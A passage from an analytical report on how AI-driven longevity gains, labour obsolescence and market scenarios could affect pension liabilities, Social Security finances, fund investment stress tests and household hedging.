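ln(death rate) = a + b × k

Here a is the average level for that age, k is the general level of mortality in a given year, and b measures how strongly mortality at that age responds to changes in k. Forecasters usually assume that k will keep falling at its average past pace. A breakthrough therefore does not affect the forecast until it has reduced deaths.

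Past death rates reflect the medicine of their time, and AI could speed up its own progress, which a steady trend would not capture. Dave (2025) calls this the "precedent problem" in *How Might the Use of AI to Improve Life Expectancy Impact Traditional Actuarial Methods*.

Forecasters have misjudged smaller changes than this, in both directions. The UK Government Actuary's Department explains in *Calibrating tomorrow* (2026) that forecasts from the 1980s to the 2000s repeatedly underestimated how fast death rates would fall, especially for older men. From about 2011, the gains from treating heart disease slowed and forecasts became too optimistic. Britain's latest official projections assume that death rates will eventually fall by 1.1% a year, compared with 1.2% in earlier projections, with high and low variants of 1.5% and 0.5%.

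None of these comes close to Amodei's suggestion. At 1.1% a year, death rates fall by two-thirds in a century. To fall that far in a decade, they would have to drop by about 10.5% a year, seven times as fast as in the high variant. The department acknowledges that the true range is likely to be much wider than the one its variants cover.

Forecasters disagree about life expectancy even without assuming an AI breakthrough. Social Security's trustees expect American men's life expectancy at 65 to rise by 4.4 years by 2100, while the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group, expects a rise of only 1.6 years (Shin 2026, *Social Security Outlook, June 2026*).

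Dave recommends making a separate forecast for each cause of longer life, such as less smoking, less obesity and wider use of AI in diagnosis, and then combining the forecasts. This makes the assumptions about AI visible, but someone still has to guess how many deaths AI will prevent. Tan (2025), in *Implications of AI Advancement on Human Lifespan*, sees no clear evidence yet that AI is lengthening lives and suggests watching for early signs, such as fewer late-stage diagnoses and more successful operations. Both essays come from the Society of Actuaries' collection *The Potential Impact of AI on Human Longevity* (2025) and express their authors' own views, not the profession's.

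### Discount rates and inflation

Higher interest rates reduce a pension fund's liabilities by an amount that depends on its duration, which is roughly the average time until it pays out:

new liabilities = old liabilities × e^(−duration × change in rate)

A rise in rates of two percentage points multiplies liabilities with a duration of 15 years by 0.74. The fund whose liabilities had grown to 125 because of longer lives would then owe about 93, less than it started with. If rates fell by two points instead, it would owe 169. Longer lives also lengthen the duration, and at 17 years the fund would owe 89 after the rise in rates.

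Real yields can move in either direction. The real yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by about 0.8 percentage points between June and early December 2026. If long-term yields rose as much, an inflation-linked fund's liabilities would have fallen by about 11%. Forecasters didn't predict that rise either. The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Economic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) projected that real rates would stay fairly low at first and take up to 20 years to reach 2.3%, but the ten-year yield was already above 2.9% by December.

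AI could raise or lower inflation. If pensions rise fully with prices, inflation alone has little effect on liabilities, and only a change in real interest rates matters. If pensions are fixed in dollars, a two-point rise in inflation that also raised interest rates by two points would cut liabilities from 100 to 74, and members would bear the loss because their pensions would buy less. Many British schemes raise pensions with inflation up to a cap, so their members lose purchasing power when inflation exceeds it.

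An actuary should not count the same change twice. An inflation-linked fund's liabilities fall from 125 to 93 only if real rates rise by two points. If ordinary bond yields rise only because investors expect more inflation, the liabilities stay at 125.

### Pay, contributions and retirement ages

Lower salary growth reduces liabilities when pensions depend on final pay. Suppose the fund owes 30 of its 100 in liabilities to working members, and its actuaries assume that their pay will beat inflation by 1% a year for another 12 years. If their pay only keeps up with inflation, the 30 falls to about 27. The fund generally still owes the pensions that members have already earned, so an 80% fall in pay reduces its liabilities by much less than 80%.

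Contributions would fall much further. Suppose the fund is 20 short of what it owes, and the employer contributes 20% of its yearly payroll of 20, which is 4 a year. Of this, 2 pays for the pensions members are currently earning and 2 reduces the shortfall.

| Per year | Before | After pay falls 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 20 | 4 |
| Contributions for new pensions | 2 | 0.4 |
| Contributions towards the shortfall | 2 | 0.4 |
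| Pensions paid out | 5 | 5 |
| Pensions paid minus contributions | 1 | 4.2 |

The drop in contributions for new pensions does little harm, because members are earning fewer of them. The fund does lose from the drop in payments towards the shortfall, since the employer would now take 50 years to fill the gap instead of ten, ignoring interest. A fund can avoid this by agreeing shortfall payments as fixed sums instead of a percentage of pay.

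Fixed payments help only if the employer can make them, which depends on whether its revenue would survive a collapse in wages. A profitable parent company is no help unless it has a legal duty to support the fund.

The retirement age is harder to predict. Governments normally raise it as people live longer, and *Calibrating tomorrow* notes that higher longevity assumptions could bring forward an increase in Britain's State Pension age by many years. But raising the age saves money at the expense of people who may be out of work until they reach it. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) suggests that after permanent job losses, American politicians might instead lower the age for full Social Security benefits, partly to free up jobs.

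People may also retire early without any change in the rules. The Roosevelt Institute (2026) warns that long spells of unemployment can push older workers to claim retirement benefits early or turn to disability insurance. Early retirement costs a pension fund more unless the fund reduces early pensions enough to compensate. Suppose a member starts drawing a pension at 60 instead of 65 and receives it for 30 years instead of 25. At a real interest rate of 2%, the fund breaks even if it cuts the yearly pension by about 21%. If its rules cut the pension by only 10%, the member costs 14% more than if they had retired at 65.

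### Closed and open funds

A closed fund admits no new members, and its existing members have often stopped earning new pensions. It should focus on lifespans and interest rates, and also on the employer if the fund has a shortfall.

An open fund still admits new members, and its assumptions often depend on continuing to do so. With decades of contributions ahead, it can wait for shares to recover after a crash. American public funds generally discount their liabilities at their expected investment return, which is higher than the yield on safe bonds.

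Labour obsolescence could turn an open fund into a closed one within a few years. The fund would then have less time to recover from losses and good reason to hold more bonds. If it lowered its discount rate from 6.5% to 5% as a result, its liabilities would rise from 100 to 125, the same increase as from the large gain in lifespans. An open fund should therefore also value its promises as though no new members would join.

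### Social Security and other pensions paid from wages

Social Security is mostly a pay-as-you-go system, in which taxes on today's wages pay today's pensions. PLANSPONSOR's *Social Security Payment Reductions Expected in 2032* reports the program's income and spending for 2025. The other columns show what would have happened if taxable pay had been lower and nothing else had changed.

| Trillions of dollars | 2025 | Pay down 10%, as in the AI bust | Pay down 80%, as in both collapses |
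|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll taxes | 1.32 | 1.19 | 0.26 |
| Interest and taxes on benefits | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Spending | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Shortfall | 0.16 | 0.29 | 1.22 |

A 10% fall in pay would nearly double the shortfall. After an 80% fall, the system's reserves, which cover about 18 months of spending, would run out in about two years. Income would then cover only a fifth of scheduled benefits. (Revenue might fall by slightly less than 80%, because earnings above $184,500 are already exempt from the tax.)

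Official projections do not include a scenario this severe. The Social Security Administration's *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) gives a best estimate that the combined reserves will run out in 2034, when income will cover 83% of benefits. In its high-cost case, they run out in 2032, when income will cover 74%. The main cause is an ageing population, which reduces the number of workers per beneficiary from 2.6 in 2025 to 1.9 by 2075 in the best estimate. An 80% fall in pay would reduce revenue as much as a drop from 2.6 workers per beneficiary to about 0.5.

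The trustees think costs as a share of payroll are unlikely to fall outside the range of their low-cost and high-cost cases. But in all their cases they assume that workers' share of output stays constant in the long run, because they think the shares of workers and owners tend to settle over time. According to government figures, workers' share fell by 0.34% a year between 1999 and 2024. If that decline continued from 2035 to 2100, pay would end up a fifth smaller relative to the economy than the trustees assume, even if AI did not make labour obsolete.

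Social Security's trustees sometimes revise their assumption about workers' share of GDP. In 2025 they lowered its long-run level, one of four reasons the projected 75-year deficit rose from 3.50% to 3.82% of taxable payroll, according to the Center for Retirement Research (2025). Their 2026 assumptions, however, treat AI mainly as a source of higher productivity, which raises wages. Moneywise reports that the Center finds the 2026 report's more optimistic assumptions "unpersuasive".

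AI might raise wages, but the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Long-Term Outlook for Social Security* (2025) finds that faster wage growth narrows Social Security's deficit only modestly. Higher wages bring in more tax but also lead to higher pensions, because the starting benefit depends on average wages around the time a person reaches 60. After that, benefits rise with prices.

Under this rule, if average pay fell by 80% before the earners in the 55-year-old household turned 60, their starting benefits would fall by about as much unless Congress changed the formula. A pension of $24,000 a year would become about $4,800. Someone who had already turned 60 would largely escape this cut, but not the later cut when reserves run out. The formula uses the average pay of people who have jobs, so the cut would be smaller if the collapse came through mass layoffs and the remaining workers kept their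 pay.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, argues that AI is unlikely to erode the tax base. ITIF (2026) calculates that workers' share of income would have to fall from 57% to about 52% in a single year before American tax revenue fell, and that economic growth would make up the loss by the following year. It expects most displaced workers to find new jobs, as they did after earlier waves of automation. This is a good argument against panic over gradual change. But if labour becomes obsolete, displaced workers will find few new jobs. Stable revenue also isn't enough for Social Security, which needs its revenue to grow as the population ages.

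Recent projections suggest that federal revenue could still rise if labour's share of income falls. The Yale Budget Lab modelled rapid growth of 3.3% a year with a falling labour share and found that revenue would be $216 billion higher in 2030 (Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026)). The gain would be roughly twice as large if workers kept their current share of income, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026), because the government taxes income from capital more lightly than income from work.

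Dynan and colleagues reach a similar result over 30 years. In their most severe scenario, AI puts 6% of workers out of a job and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. Federal debt is still 49 percentage points of GDP lower than in the official projection, because the economy grows much faster. If the extra income also went to well-paid workers, debt would be 94 points lower. Elmendorf told Columbia Gorge News that the improvement depends on politicians doing nothing to help people hurt by the disruption, which he neither expects nor recommends.

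These studies describe economies in which most people still work, and they measure all federal revenue. Social Security's payroll tax doesn't apply to profits, dividends or capital gains. In a capital boom, the country could easily afford its pensions, but Congress would have to pay for them with other taxes. In the double loss, Congress might struggle to find the money from any source.

### How to record a scenario without planning on it

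Suppose a fund's trustees see a 10% chance that its liabilities will rise from 100 to 125 because members live much longer. They could add the expected increase to their central assumption and plan for 102.5. That would raise contributions now, and the fund would still be 22.5 short if members did live that long. It is better to keep the central assumption in line with current evidence and separately test how the fund would cope with liabilities of 125.

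The Government Actuary's Department does something close to this. It uses the official projection as its central view, for consistency across government, and runs scenarios around it. Dave similarly distinguishes an actuary's best estimate from unlikely events that a fund or insurer should hold extra capital against. Tan would add a margin to the central assumption as evidence accumulates, and suggests testing lifespans 5, 10 and 15 years longer.

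A scenario should change all related assumptions together. The table applies this to the example fund, assuming inflation-linked pensions and a duration of 15 years.

| Scenario | Members' lives | Real interest rate | Liabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | As projected | No change | 100 |
| Capital boom | About 7 years longer | Up 2 points | 93 |
| Double loss | About 7 years longer | No change | 125 |
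| AI bust | As projected | Down 1 point | 116 |

People live longer in both collapses because AI that can do nearly all paid work could probably do medical research too, although clinical trials would still take time. If real rates rose by four points in the capital boom, as in the annuity example, liabilities would fall to 69. The trustees should also look at each change separately. The 93 seems reassuring only because two large changes happen to offset each other, and people could start living longer years before interest rates rise, or without rates rising at all.

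For each scenario, the trustees should write down the changed assumptions and their source, the effect on liabilities, and what evidence would lead them to revise the central assumption. For longer lives, that evidence might be three consecutive years in which national death rates fall by more than 3%, twice the pace of Britain's high variant. The trustees should also agree what they would do if that happened, such as asking the employer for more money or insuring some of the pensions. Otherwise the scenario is likely to go unused until it is too late to act on it.

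## Setting and stress-testing a pension fund's investments

Many pension trustees spent 2026 cutting or reviewing their funds' AI holdings. Cutting them protects a fund against an AI bust, but a worker who fears labour obsolescence has reason to keep these shares, because they might surge if pay collapses. The trustees are mostly right in the case of a defined benefit fund that already has enough money to cover its promised pensions, because it needs few shares to get through a capital boom. The same cuts could be a mistake for younger members of defined contribution plans.

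### What trustees are doing

American state and local pension funds held an estimated $578–707 billion in AI-related companies at the end of June 2026, or 9–11% of their assets, according to the Equable Institute, a nonprofit that studies public pensions (Ehsan, 2026, *State Pension Funds Have at Least $578 Billion Riding on Tumbling AI*). Their index funds' AI holdings grew automatically as AI shares rose, and few trustees set out to own this much. The listed shares that the pension funds report are now 35% invested in 51 AI-related companies. Colorado's public employees' fund ranks first in Chief Investment Officer's *When Tech Firms’ AI Exposure Increases, So Do Public Pensions’*, with 18.7% of its assets in AI-related companies.

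The funds have little room for losses. Equable Institute's *State of Pensions 2026* puts their funding ratio, which is assets divided by the present value of promised pensions, at 85%. They are $1.13 trillion short, even though employers already contribute a record 32% of payroll. If the AI holdings fell by 70% and nothing else changed, the shortfall would grow by more than a third. *The Same Bet, A Thousand Times*, by Equable's director, Randazzo, argues that the largest state funds have clustered in the same investments. If those investments fell, many states would therefore need extra money at the same time.

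In the first half of 2026, CalPERS, the Californian public employees' fund, sold 26% of the shares it held directly in Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Tesla and spread the money over hundreds of companies, according to 许's *美国最大养老金撤退！Calpers大幅砍仓“Mag 7”转投私募*, which draws on a Financial Times interview. It still had 10.4% of its assets in AI-related companies at the end of June. CalPERS is also buying more private equity, which its deputy investment chief expects to cushion the fund if listed shares fall. Part of that protection is illusory, because funds value private companies less often and so record their losses later. But private equity could help in a double loss if it included the new companies that were taking business from listed ones.

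Ohio's school employees' fund, which manages more than $20 billion, plans to review its whole portfolio for AI risk. The headline of 新浪网's *担忧集中度风险，大型养老金计划减持AI投资* (2026) describes this as a cut in AI investments, but the report mentions only a review. British schemes with more than £200 billion had earlier moved money out of American shares or bought protection against a fall, Cumbo and McDougall reported in *UK. Pensions dump US equities over AI fears*.

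On 22 October 2026 The Pensions Regulator, which supervises British workplace schemes, warned that they may have "hidden exposure" to AI (Professional Pensions' *TPR publishes guidance to help guard against 'hidden' AI portfolio exposure* (2026) carried the announcement). The regulator's reasoning is that so many industries now depend on AI that even a diversified portfolio may be exposed to the same risks. Actuarial Post's *TPR guidance on “hidden” AI risks in pension portfolios* lists what it expects of trustees:

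- add up direct and indirect AI exposure across all types of asset
- test the portfolio under severe but plausible market stress
- check whether diversification would still work if assets started to fall together
- challenge advisers and investment managers
- take action that is proportionate to the scheme's circumstances

This advice is sensible for an AI bust, but trustees could follow all of it without asking what would happen to contributions and lifespans if AI replaced their members at work.

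### What would happen to the example fund

Suppose the example fund has assets of 100 and liabilities of 100. It keeps 50 in a broad share fund and 50 in inflation-linked bonds with the same 15-year duration as its pensions.

In the capital boom, the shares triple to 150. Real interest rates rise by two percentage points, which reduces the bonds to 37. Liabilities fall to 93, because the higher rates outweigh the cost of longer lives. The funding ratio is

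(150 + 37) / 93 = about 200%

In the double loss, the shares fall to 40, the bonds stay at 50 and longer lives raise liabilities to 125, so the ratio is 72%. In the AI bust, the shares fall to 30, and the ratio would be 80% if interest rates didn't change. A one-point fall in rates lowers it to 76%, because the bonds gain 8 while liabilities grow by 16.

The table compares this fund with three others. One of them has replaced half of its AI shares with other shares. Its results are based on the assumptions that AI companies start at 35% of the share fund and that their shares go up fivefold, fall 50% or fall 70%, as in the earlier rough guesses.

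| Fund's investments | Capital boom | Double loss | AI bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% in shares | 275% | 67% | 61% |
| 50% in shares | 202% | 72% | 76% |
| 50% in shares, half the usual AI holding | 173% | 75% | 79% |
| 20% in shares | 129% | 77% | 90% |

Halving the AI shares adds 3 points to the ratio in each of the bad scenarios and subtracts 29 in the boom. That might be a poor trade for a household about to lose its pay, but the fund can accept the smaller gain in the boom because it would still have far more than it owes.

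Cutting all shares to 20% helps a lot in the AI bust but adds only 5 points to the funding ratio in the double loss, where most of the damage comes from longer lives. If members lived only as long as projected, the original fund's ratio in the double loss would be 90% instead of 72%. A fund worried about the double loss should therefore consider longevity swaps as well as its shares. In a longevity swap, the fund makes fixed, scheduled payments to an insurer or reinsurer, which pays the actual pensions for as long as members live. The fund pays a fee for this, and the insurer would face claims from many funds at once, but the swap is still a more direct hedge than any available to households.

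### How many shares a fund needs for a boom

A fund with no shares would not be safe either. If people lived longer and interest rates stayed the same, its assets would remain at 100 while its liabilities rose to 125. To cover the difference with shares that triple, it needs an amount x such that

3x + (100 − x) = 125

so x is 12.5. One-eighth of its assets in shares is enough. If interest rates also rose by two points, 8% would do. Any shares beyond that are there to earn a return in ordinary times, or to pay for benefits the fund hasn't promised.

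The case for keeping more shares, including AI shares, is stronger when the fund is underfunded. A fund with 80 in assets would need 22.5 in shares, or 28% of its portfolio. If its employer is a city that relies on taxes on wages, large gains on the fund's shares may be the only way to fill the gap after wages collapse. Similarly, Randazzo told Ehsan that a good AI outcome could do a lot to stabilise American public funds. But most of these funds already hold well over 28% in shares, so they don't need to buy extra AI shares as a hedge.

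Members might also prefer a riskier fund if they would share the surplus. In the capital boom, the example fund ends up with 94 more than it owes. Depending on the fund's rules, that money might raise pensions, reduce the employer's contributions or go back to the employer. Former workers benefit only if it raises pensions. If the employer keeps the surplus but could go bankrupt in a bust, members bear much of the risk for little of the gain.

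British private-sector schemes are in a better position to hold few shares. According to The Pensions Regulator's *Market oversight market volatility and what trustees should do* (2025), 82% of defined benefit schemes had enough assets to meet their own funding targets. The funding code, as set out in the regulator's *Investment and risk management considerations*, also requires trustees to aim for a "low dependency" portfolio as a scheme matures. This means roughly matching investments to the pensions due, so that the scheme is unlikely to need more money from the employer. For most of these schemes, members living longer than expected is a bigger risk than a crash in AI shares.

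### Tracing the exposure

A stress test should start with a list of everything the fund owns that depends on AI. Benham and MacLellan point out in *AI Exposure Is a Total Portfolio Question* that most public plans have checked only their listed shares, although private equity, private credit, property, infrastructure and bonds can also depend on AI. For example, a fund might own shares in Nvidia, a loan to a data centre that buys Nvidia's chips, and a power station that supplies the data centre. A fall in spending on AI would hurt all three, even though the accounts list them separately.

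On Equable's higher estimate, private equity and corporate debt make up about $130 billion of the $707 billion, so a review of listed shares alone would miss nearly a fifth of the exposure. The true proportion could be larger, because Equable doesn't fully count private holdings. Even listed shares can be hard to trace. Randazzo complains in *Are public pensions embracing AI too much?* (Royal, 2026) that some public funds lack good regular reports on them. The Bank of England warned in July 2026 that some AI financing is too opaque for anyone to judge the size of the risk, according to 中财网's *养老金AI集中风险恐被低估 监管敦促立即压力测试* (2026).

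The employer belongs on the list too. If it builds data centres or sells equipment to AI companies, it could lose its profits in the same month that the fund loses its investments.

### Moving everything together

The trustees should then change assets, liabilities and contributions at the same time. *Recent AI developments*, by consultants at Hymans Robertson in Actuarial Post, notes that AI could cost members their jobs and weaken the employer's ability to support the scheme. The table assumes the employer has ten years to fill any shortfall and gives the yearly payment as a share of the remaining payroll, ignoring interest. The second fund starts with 40 in shares and 40 in bonds.

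| | Fund starts with 100 | Payment needed | Fund starts with 80 | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth | 100% | none | 80% | 10% of payroll |
| Capital boom | 202% | none | 162% | none |
| Double loss | 72% | 88% of payroll | 58% | 133% of payroll |
| AI bust | 76% | 16% of payroll | 61% | 25% of payroll |

The two bad scenarios leave the first fund with similar funding ratios, but the double loss is far worse because the payroll has shrunk by 80%. A stress test of assets and liabilities alone would not show the smaller payroll. Only an employer whose revenue didn't depend on wages could hope to cover the shortfall.

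Testing whether assets would fall together can also show that a pension fund that has matched only half its liabilities ends up better funded if bonds fall in a crash, even though this hurts most investors. Suppose real interest rates rose in the AI bust, as they did in the autumn 2026 sell-off. With a one-point rise, the first fund's assets would drop to 73, compared with 88 in the original version, but its liabilities would drop to 86, so its funding ratio would be 85% instead of 76%.

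This is less comforting for funds that borrow to match the rest of their liabilities. Some British schemes use liability-driven investment (LDI), where 50 of bonds and cash might support contracts that behave like 100 of bonds. A two-percentage-point rise in rates would cost such a fund about 26, more than half of what it had set aside, and it would need cash quickly. In 2022 a jump in British government bond yields forced many schemes to sell bonds into a falling market until the Bank of England stepped in. If rates rose before shares did in a capital boom, a fund might have to sell half its shares just before they tripled.

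### Choosing limits and triggers

A limit on AI holdings should depend on the loss the employer could make good:

largest AI holding = loss the employer could cover / assumed fall in AI assets

If the employer could pay an extra 1 a year for ten years and AI assets might fall by 70%, the fund should hold at most 10 / 0.7, or about 14, in AI assets. The limit should be lower still, since other shares would fall as well. The example fund has about 17.5 in listed AI shares alone, so its trustees should either sell some or ask the employer for a stronger guarantee.

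Triggers are decisions that trustees make before a boom or a crash makes deciding harder. Suppose the trustees agree to cut shares to 15 when the funding ratio reaches 110%. If nothing else changes, that happens after shares have risen by 20%, and the cut leaves the fund with 95 in bonds. The table shows two ways markets could move next, with interest rates unchanged in both.

| What happens next | With the trigger | Without it |
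|---|---|---|
| Shares reach three times their starting price and members live longer | 106% | 160% |
| Shares fall to 40% below their starting price | 102% | 80% |

With the trigger, the fund misses most of the gains from the boom but can pay every pension in both cases. It keeps 15 in shares to help pay for pensions if members live longer. A fund that had already hedged longevity could sell those shares too.

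It is better for a bad-news trigger, say a ratio below 90%, to raise the employer's payments than to sell shares automatically, because selling after a fall could lock in the loss. The fund also needs cash to pay pensions in the meantime. In the earlier example, an 80% fall in pay raised the gap between pensions and contributions from 1 to 4.2 a year, so covering the gap for three years would take about 13. Bonds that mature in those years could provide the cash.

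Pension funds that borrow should decide which assets they would sell first. The Pensions Regulator's *Market oversight how well pension schemes are prepared for LDI risk* describes schemes that plan to sell the funds they hold in a fixed order. It warns that such plans can lead schemes to concentrate sales in a few markets, or to sell assets "without due consideration of market pricing". A pension fund that plans to sell its AI shares first because they are easy to sell might want to reconsider that order.

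### Who bears the loss

In a defined benefit system, employers, taxpayers and sometimes workers cover the fund's losses, which largely protects pensioners. *Asset Pricing and Risk Sharing Implications of Alternative Pension Plan Systems* (Coimbra, Gomes and colleagues) models an economy with such funds, then replaces them with defined contribution plans. In the model, the change makes retirees' spending more volatile and workers' spending less volatile. It also raises the safe interest rate and lowers the extra return on shares, which would be a reason for members to hold fewer shares than past returns suggest.

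The model is built to match historical returns, so it is a guide to ordinary booms and crashes. In those, it makes sense for workers to protect pensioners, because workers have years of pay ahead in which to recover. Labour obsolescence would take away those years of pay. After the double loss, the example fund would need contributions of 88% of payroll from people who had just lost 80% of their pay. Pensioners might by then be the only people in town with a reliable income, and it would be hard to justify taking more from their former colleagues to protect that income.

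A collective defined contribution plan is a compromise in which members share one fund and everyone's pension rises or falls with what the fund can afford. If the example fund worked like this, a $20,000 pension would become $14,400 after the double loss and about $40,000 after the capital boom. Pensioners would bear more risk than they do now, but the surplus would clearly belong to the members.

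The Netherlands is moving its €1.6 trillion pension system from defined benefit to defined contribution. AXA IM, an asset manager, expects this to shift money towards shares, company debt and private assets. Dutch members may therefore end up with more money invested in AI, even as trustees elsewhere worry about having too much in it.

### Default funds for people who may lose their pay

Most members of defined contribution plans never choose an investment, so the plan puts their money in a default fund. Many of these funds shift from shares to bonds as the member ages. This makes sense if pay is fairly safe, because an older worker has less future pay to fall back on. The shift works less well for someone who loses their pay at 50.

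Suppose a default fund holds 90% in shares when a member is 40 and reduces this by two percentage points a year, to 40% at 65. At 50, a member who earns $60,000 after tax and has saved $300,000 has 70% in shares. The standard rule from the life-cycle models gives 80%, so the default is reasonable. In a capital boom, the member would lose $534,000 of human capital and gain up to $420,000 on the shares, replacing 79% of the loss. (If the fund kept selling shares on the way up to stay at 70%, and the rise was steady, the gain would be about $347,000.)

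The default fund becomes unsuitable as soon as a member's pay collapses. With only a fifth of future pay left, the standard rule gives an equity share of 36%, but the fund keeps about 70% in equities because the member is still 50. If AI shares then crashed, the member would lose 28% of the pot and have little future pay to rebuild it.

The fund could also be too cautious for someone who loses one job to AI long before the boom. By the time the member is 60, the default has only 50% in shares. If shares tripled then, each $100,000 of savings would gain $100,000, instead of $140,000 at age 50. The bonds held instead might not protect the member much. AXA IM's *Global pension trends* expresses doubt that listed bonds would provide much relief if shares fell in 2026, and unlike a defined benefit fund, the member has no liabilities that shrink when bond prices fall.

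Trustees who cut AI shares in a default fund make this choice for their members. AustralianSuper, Australia's largest pension fund, planned to reduce its holdings of global shares in 2026 because of high technology valuations and rapid borrowing to fund AI, according to Slashdot's *Australia's Biggest Pension Fund To Cut Global Stocks Allocation on AI Concerns*. The cut could help a 64-year-old member avoid a crash just before retirement, but a 30-year-old, who has far more future pay than savings, would lose part of a hedge that was already too small.

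Such cuts can also reduce returns in ordinary markets. During the market turmoil over American tariffs in 2025, Australian funds sold 11.3% of the big technology shares in their default options, worth about A$6.1 billion. Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Australian pension giants trim US tech stakes ahead of market surge* reports that those companies' shares then rose by about 15%. Members missed gains of roughly A$900 million, less whatever the money earned elsewhere.

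A more precise default might take account of members' occupations. If the 50-year-old above were a programmer and a fifth of their future pay behaved like shares, the formula would give an equity share of 35% instead of 80%. If only a tenth did, it would give 57%. Nobody has estimates reliable enough to choose between those figures for programmers facing AI. People also change occupations, and many have partners in other lines of work. If human labour became fully obsolete, the differences between occupations would largely disappear, because nearly everyone would lose their pay.

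Savings are a better guide, and administrators already know how much each member has in the plan. For the same 50-year-old, the standard rule gives 52% in shares with savings of $600,000 and more than 100% with savings of $100,000, but a default based on age gives the same mix in both cases. Administrators can also see when contributions stop, but they can't tell whether the member has lost their job, moved to another employer or taken a career break. They could ask, and offer a different mix to members who don't expect to work again.

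Plans at AI companies are the clearest exception. Their staff already depend heavily on the AI industry, so the plan's default fund should invest less in it than a broad market fund does. A plan for nurses or electricians has no such reason to move away from the market.

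## What private hedging leaves uncovered and the political pressure that follows

A default fund can only invest what its members have saved, and most people have saved far too little to replace their pay. If pay collapsed, they would depend on government transfers or public ownership of capital. Before that happened, they might prefer to vote for slowing AI down.

### How few households own enough shares

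Americans as a group held a record 33% of their wealth in shares at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). But a small minority owns most of those shares. The table uses Federal Reserve estimates for the second quarter of 2026, taken from Liverance's *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (2026) and Beren's *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth* (2026).

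| Households, ranked by wealth | Share of all wealth | Share of stocks and funds outside retirement accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 32.5% | 51% |
| Next 9% | 36.4% | 37% |
| Next 40% | 28.8% | 11% |
| Bottom half | 2.3% | 0.6% |

If share prices tripled, the top tenth would get $88 of every $100 gained on these holdings, and the bottom half would get 60 cents. Liverance calculates that counting retirement accounts lowers the top tenth's share only to about 82%.

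The bottom half's share is tiny, but its exact size is uncertain. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) put it at 1.1% for the first quarter. The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts Overview* explains that the quarterly figures rely on a survey run every three years, and that those after the latest survey rely on forecasts. The drop to 0.6% probably reflects the arrival of the 2025 survey, since poorer households are unlikely to have sold half their shares in three months.

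In that survey, 56% of families owned shares in some form, but only 19% owned any directly. The median direct holding was $30,000, but a few very large portfolios raised the average to $524,300 (Beren (2026), in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly*). If $30,000 of shares tripled, the gain would replace one year of our households' pay. In the 2022 survey, the median holding in the bottom half was $12,600, presumably among families that owned any shares (Beren (2026), in *58% of Americans Own Stocks*). If that tripled, the gain would replace about five months' pay.

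The 55-year-old household needs $195,000 in shares to make up for a capital boom, and the 30-year-old household needs $448,000. About 32% of families aged 55 to 64 are worth at least $1 million, including their homes, so perhaps a third of households that age could afford the older household's hedge. Hardly any 30-year-olds could afford the $448,000 that the younger household needs. Median wealth among families headed by someone under 35 also fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025, while it rose by 37% among those headed by someone 75 or older (FitzGerald, 2026, *Why Under-35s Saw Their Median Net Worth Drop 23%*).

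Labour obsolescence would take away the wages most families depend on and leave them with whatever capital they own. This is a different problem from rising pay inequality. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) found that median income rose by 7% and average income fell by 6%, so the income gap narrowed slightly.

People in most other rich countries are less well hedged than Americans. Far fewer households own shares in Britain, France, Germany and Canada, according to Axios' *A record share of U.S. households now own stocks* (2023). In Germany, about one person in six aged 14 or over owned shares or share funds in 2024, according to the Deutsches Aktieninstitut, an association of companies that use the capital markets. The American figure counts families rather than people, which exaggerates the gap, but it would remain large on any measure. German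 state pensions are also funded mainly by contributions on wages, so Germans have less private protection and a public system that would weaken as wages fell.

### Why a cautious household might block AI

Chen's paper on AI shares also shows that a household that can't hedge may want to stop AI even when AI would make the country richer and would probably make the household richer too.

In the paper's example, each year brings a 1% chance of a leap in AI that raises total consumption by half. If it happens, the leap has a 70% chance of favouring the typical household and a 30% chance of favouring the owners of private AI companies.

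| | Before | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total consumption | 100 | 150 | 150 |
| Household's consumption | 70 | 150 | 52.5 |
| AI owners' consumption | 30 | 0 | 97.5 |

On average, a leap would raise the household's consumption from 70 to about 121. The household can instead block AI for good, which costs it 1% of its consumption every year. With a gamma of 10, it chooses to block.

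To see why, we need the formula that Chen uses to score a year of spending:

score = spending^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

When gamma is above 1, the score is always negative and gets closer to zero as spending rises. If we rescale it so that the household's current spending scores −1, then with a gamma of 10 the good outcome scores −0.001 and the bad one −13.3. However rich the good outcome makes the household, it raises the score by less than 1, while the bad outcome can lower it without limit. The average is −4.0, far worse than the −1 from current spending.

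If the household could buy a stake in the private companies, it could consume 105 in both outcomes and would have no reason to block AI. Chen concludes that calls to slow AI may partly be a rational response to a loss that nobody can insure, not just fear of technology.

That conclusion depends heavily on the example's numbers. With Chen's other assumptions, the household would give up at most about 1.2% of its consumption to block AI, so it would let AI go ahead if blocking cost slightly more than in the example. The result depends even more on gamma, which measures how cautious the household is. With a gamma of 5, the average score after a leap is −0.98, marginally better than −1, so the household would not block AI even for free. Gamma has to be about 9, a very high degree of caution, before blocking is worth 1% of consumption.

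On the other hand, the bad outcome cuts the household's consumption by only a quarter, whereas the 30-year-old could lose about three-quarters of total wealth in a double loss. If the bad outcome halved consumption and nothing else changed, a household with a gamma of 5 would give up about 6% of its consumption every year to prevent it. So if the loss is large enough, Chen's argument doesn't depend on the household being unusually cautious.

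The paper also mishandles extinction. Chen admits that the proposition behind this result holds only if the risk of extinction is left out, but the example includes a 5% chance that a leap kills everyone and scores extinction as zero. When every living household has a negative score, this ranks extinction above survival. If extinction counted as consuming nothing, the formula would make it infinitely bad, and the household would always block AI, with or without a hedge. Without the 5% risk, neither problem arises, and a household with a gamma of 10 still blocks AI.

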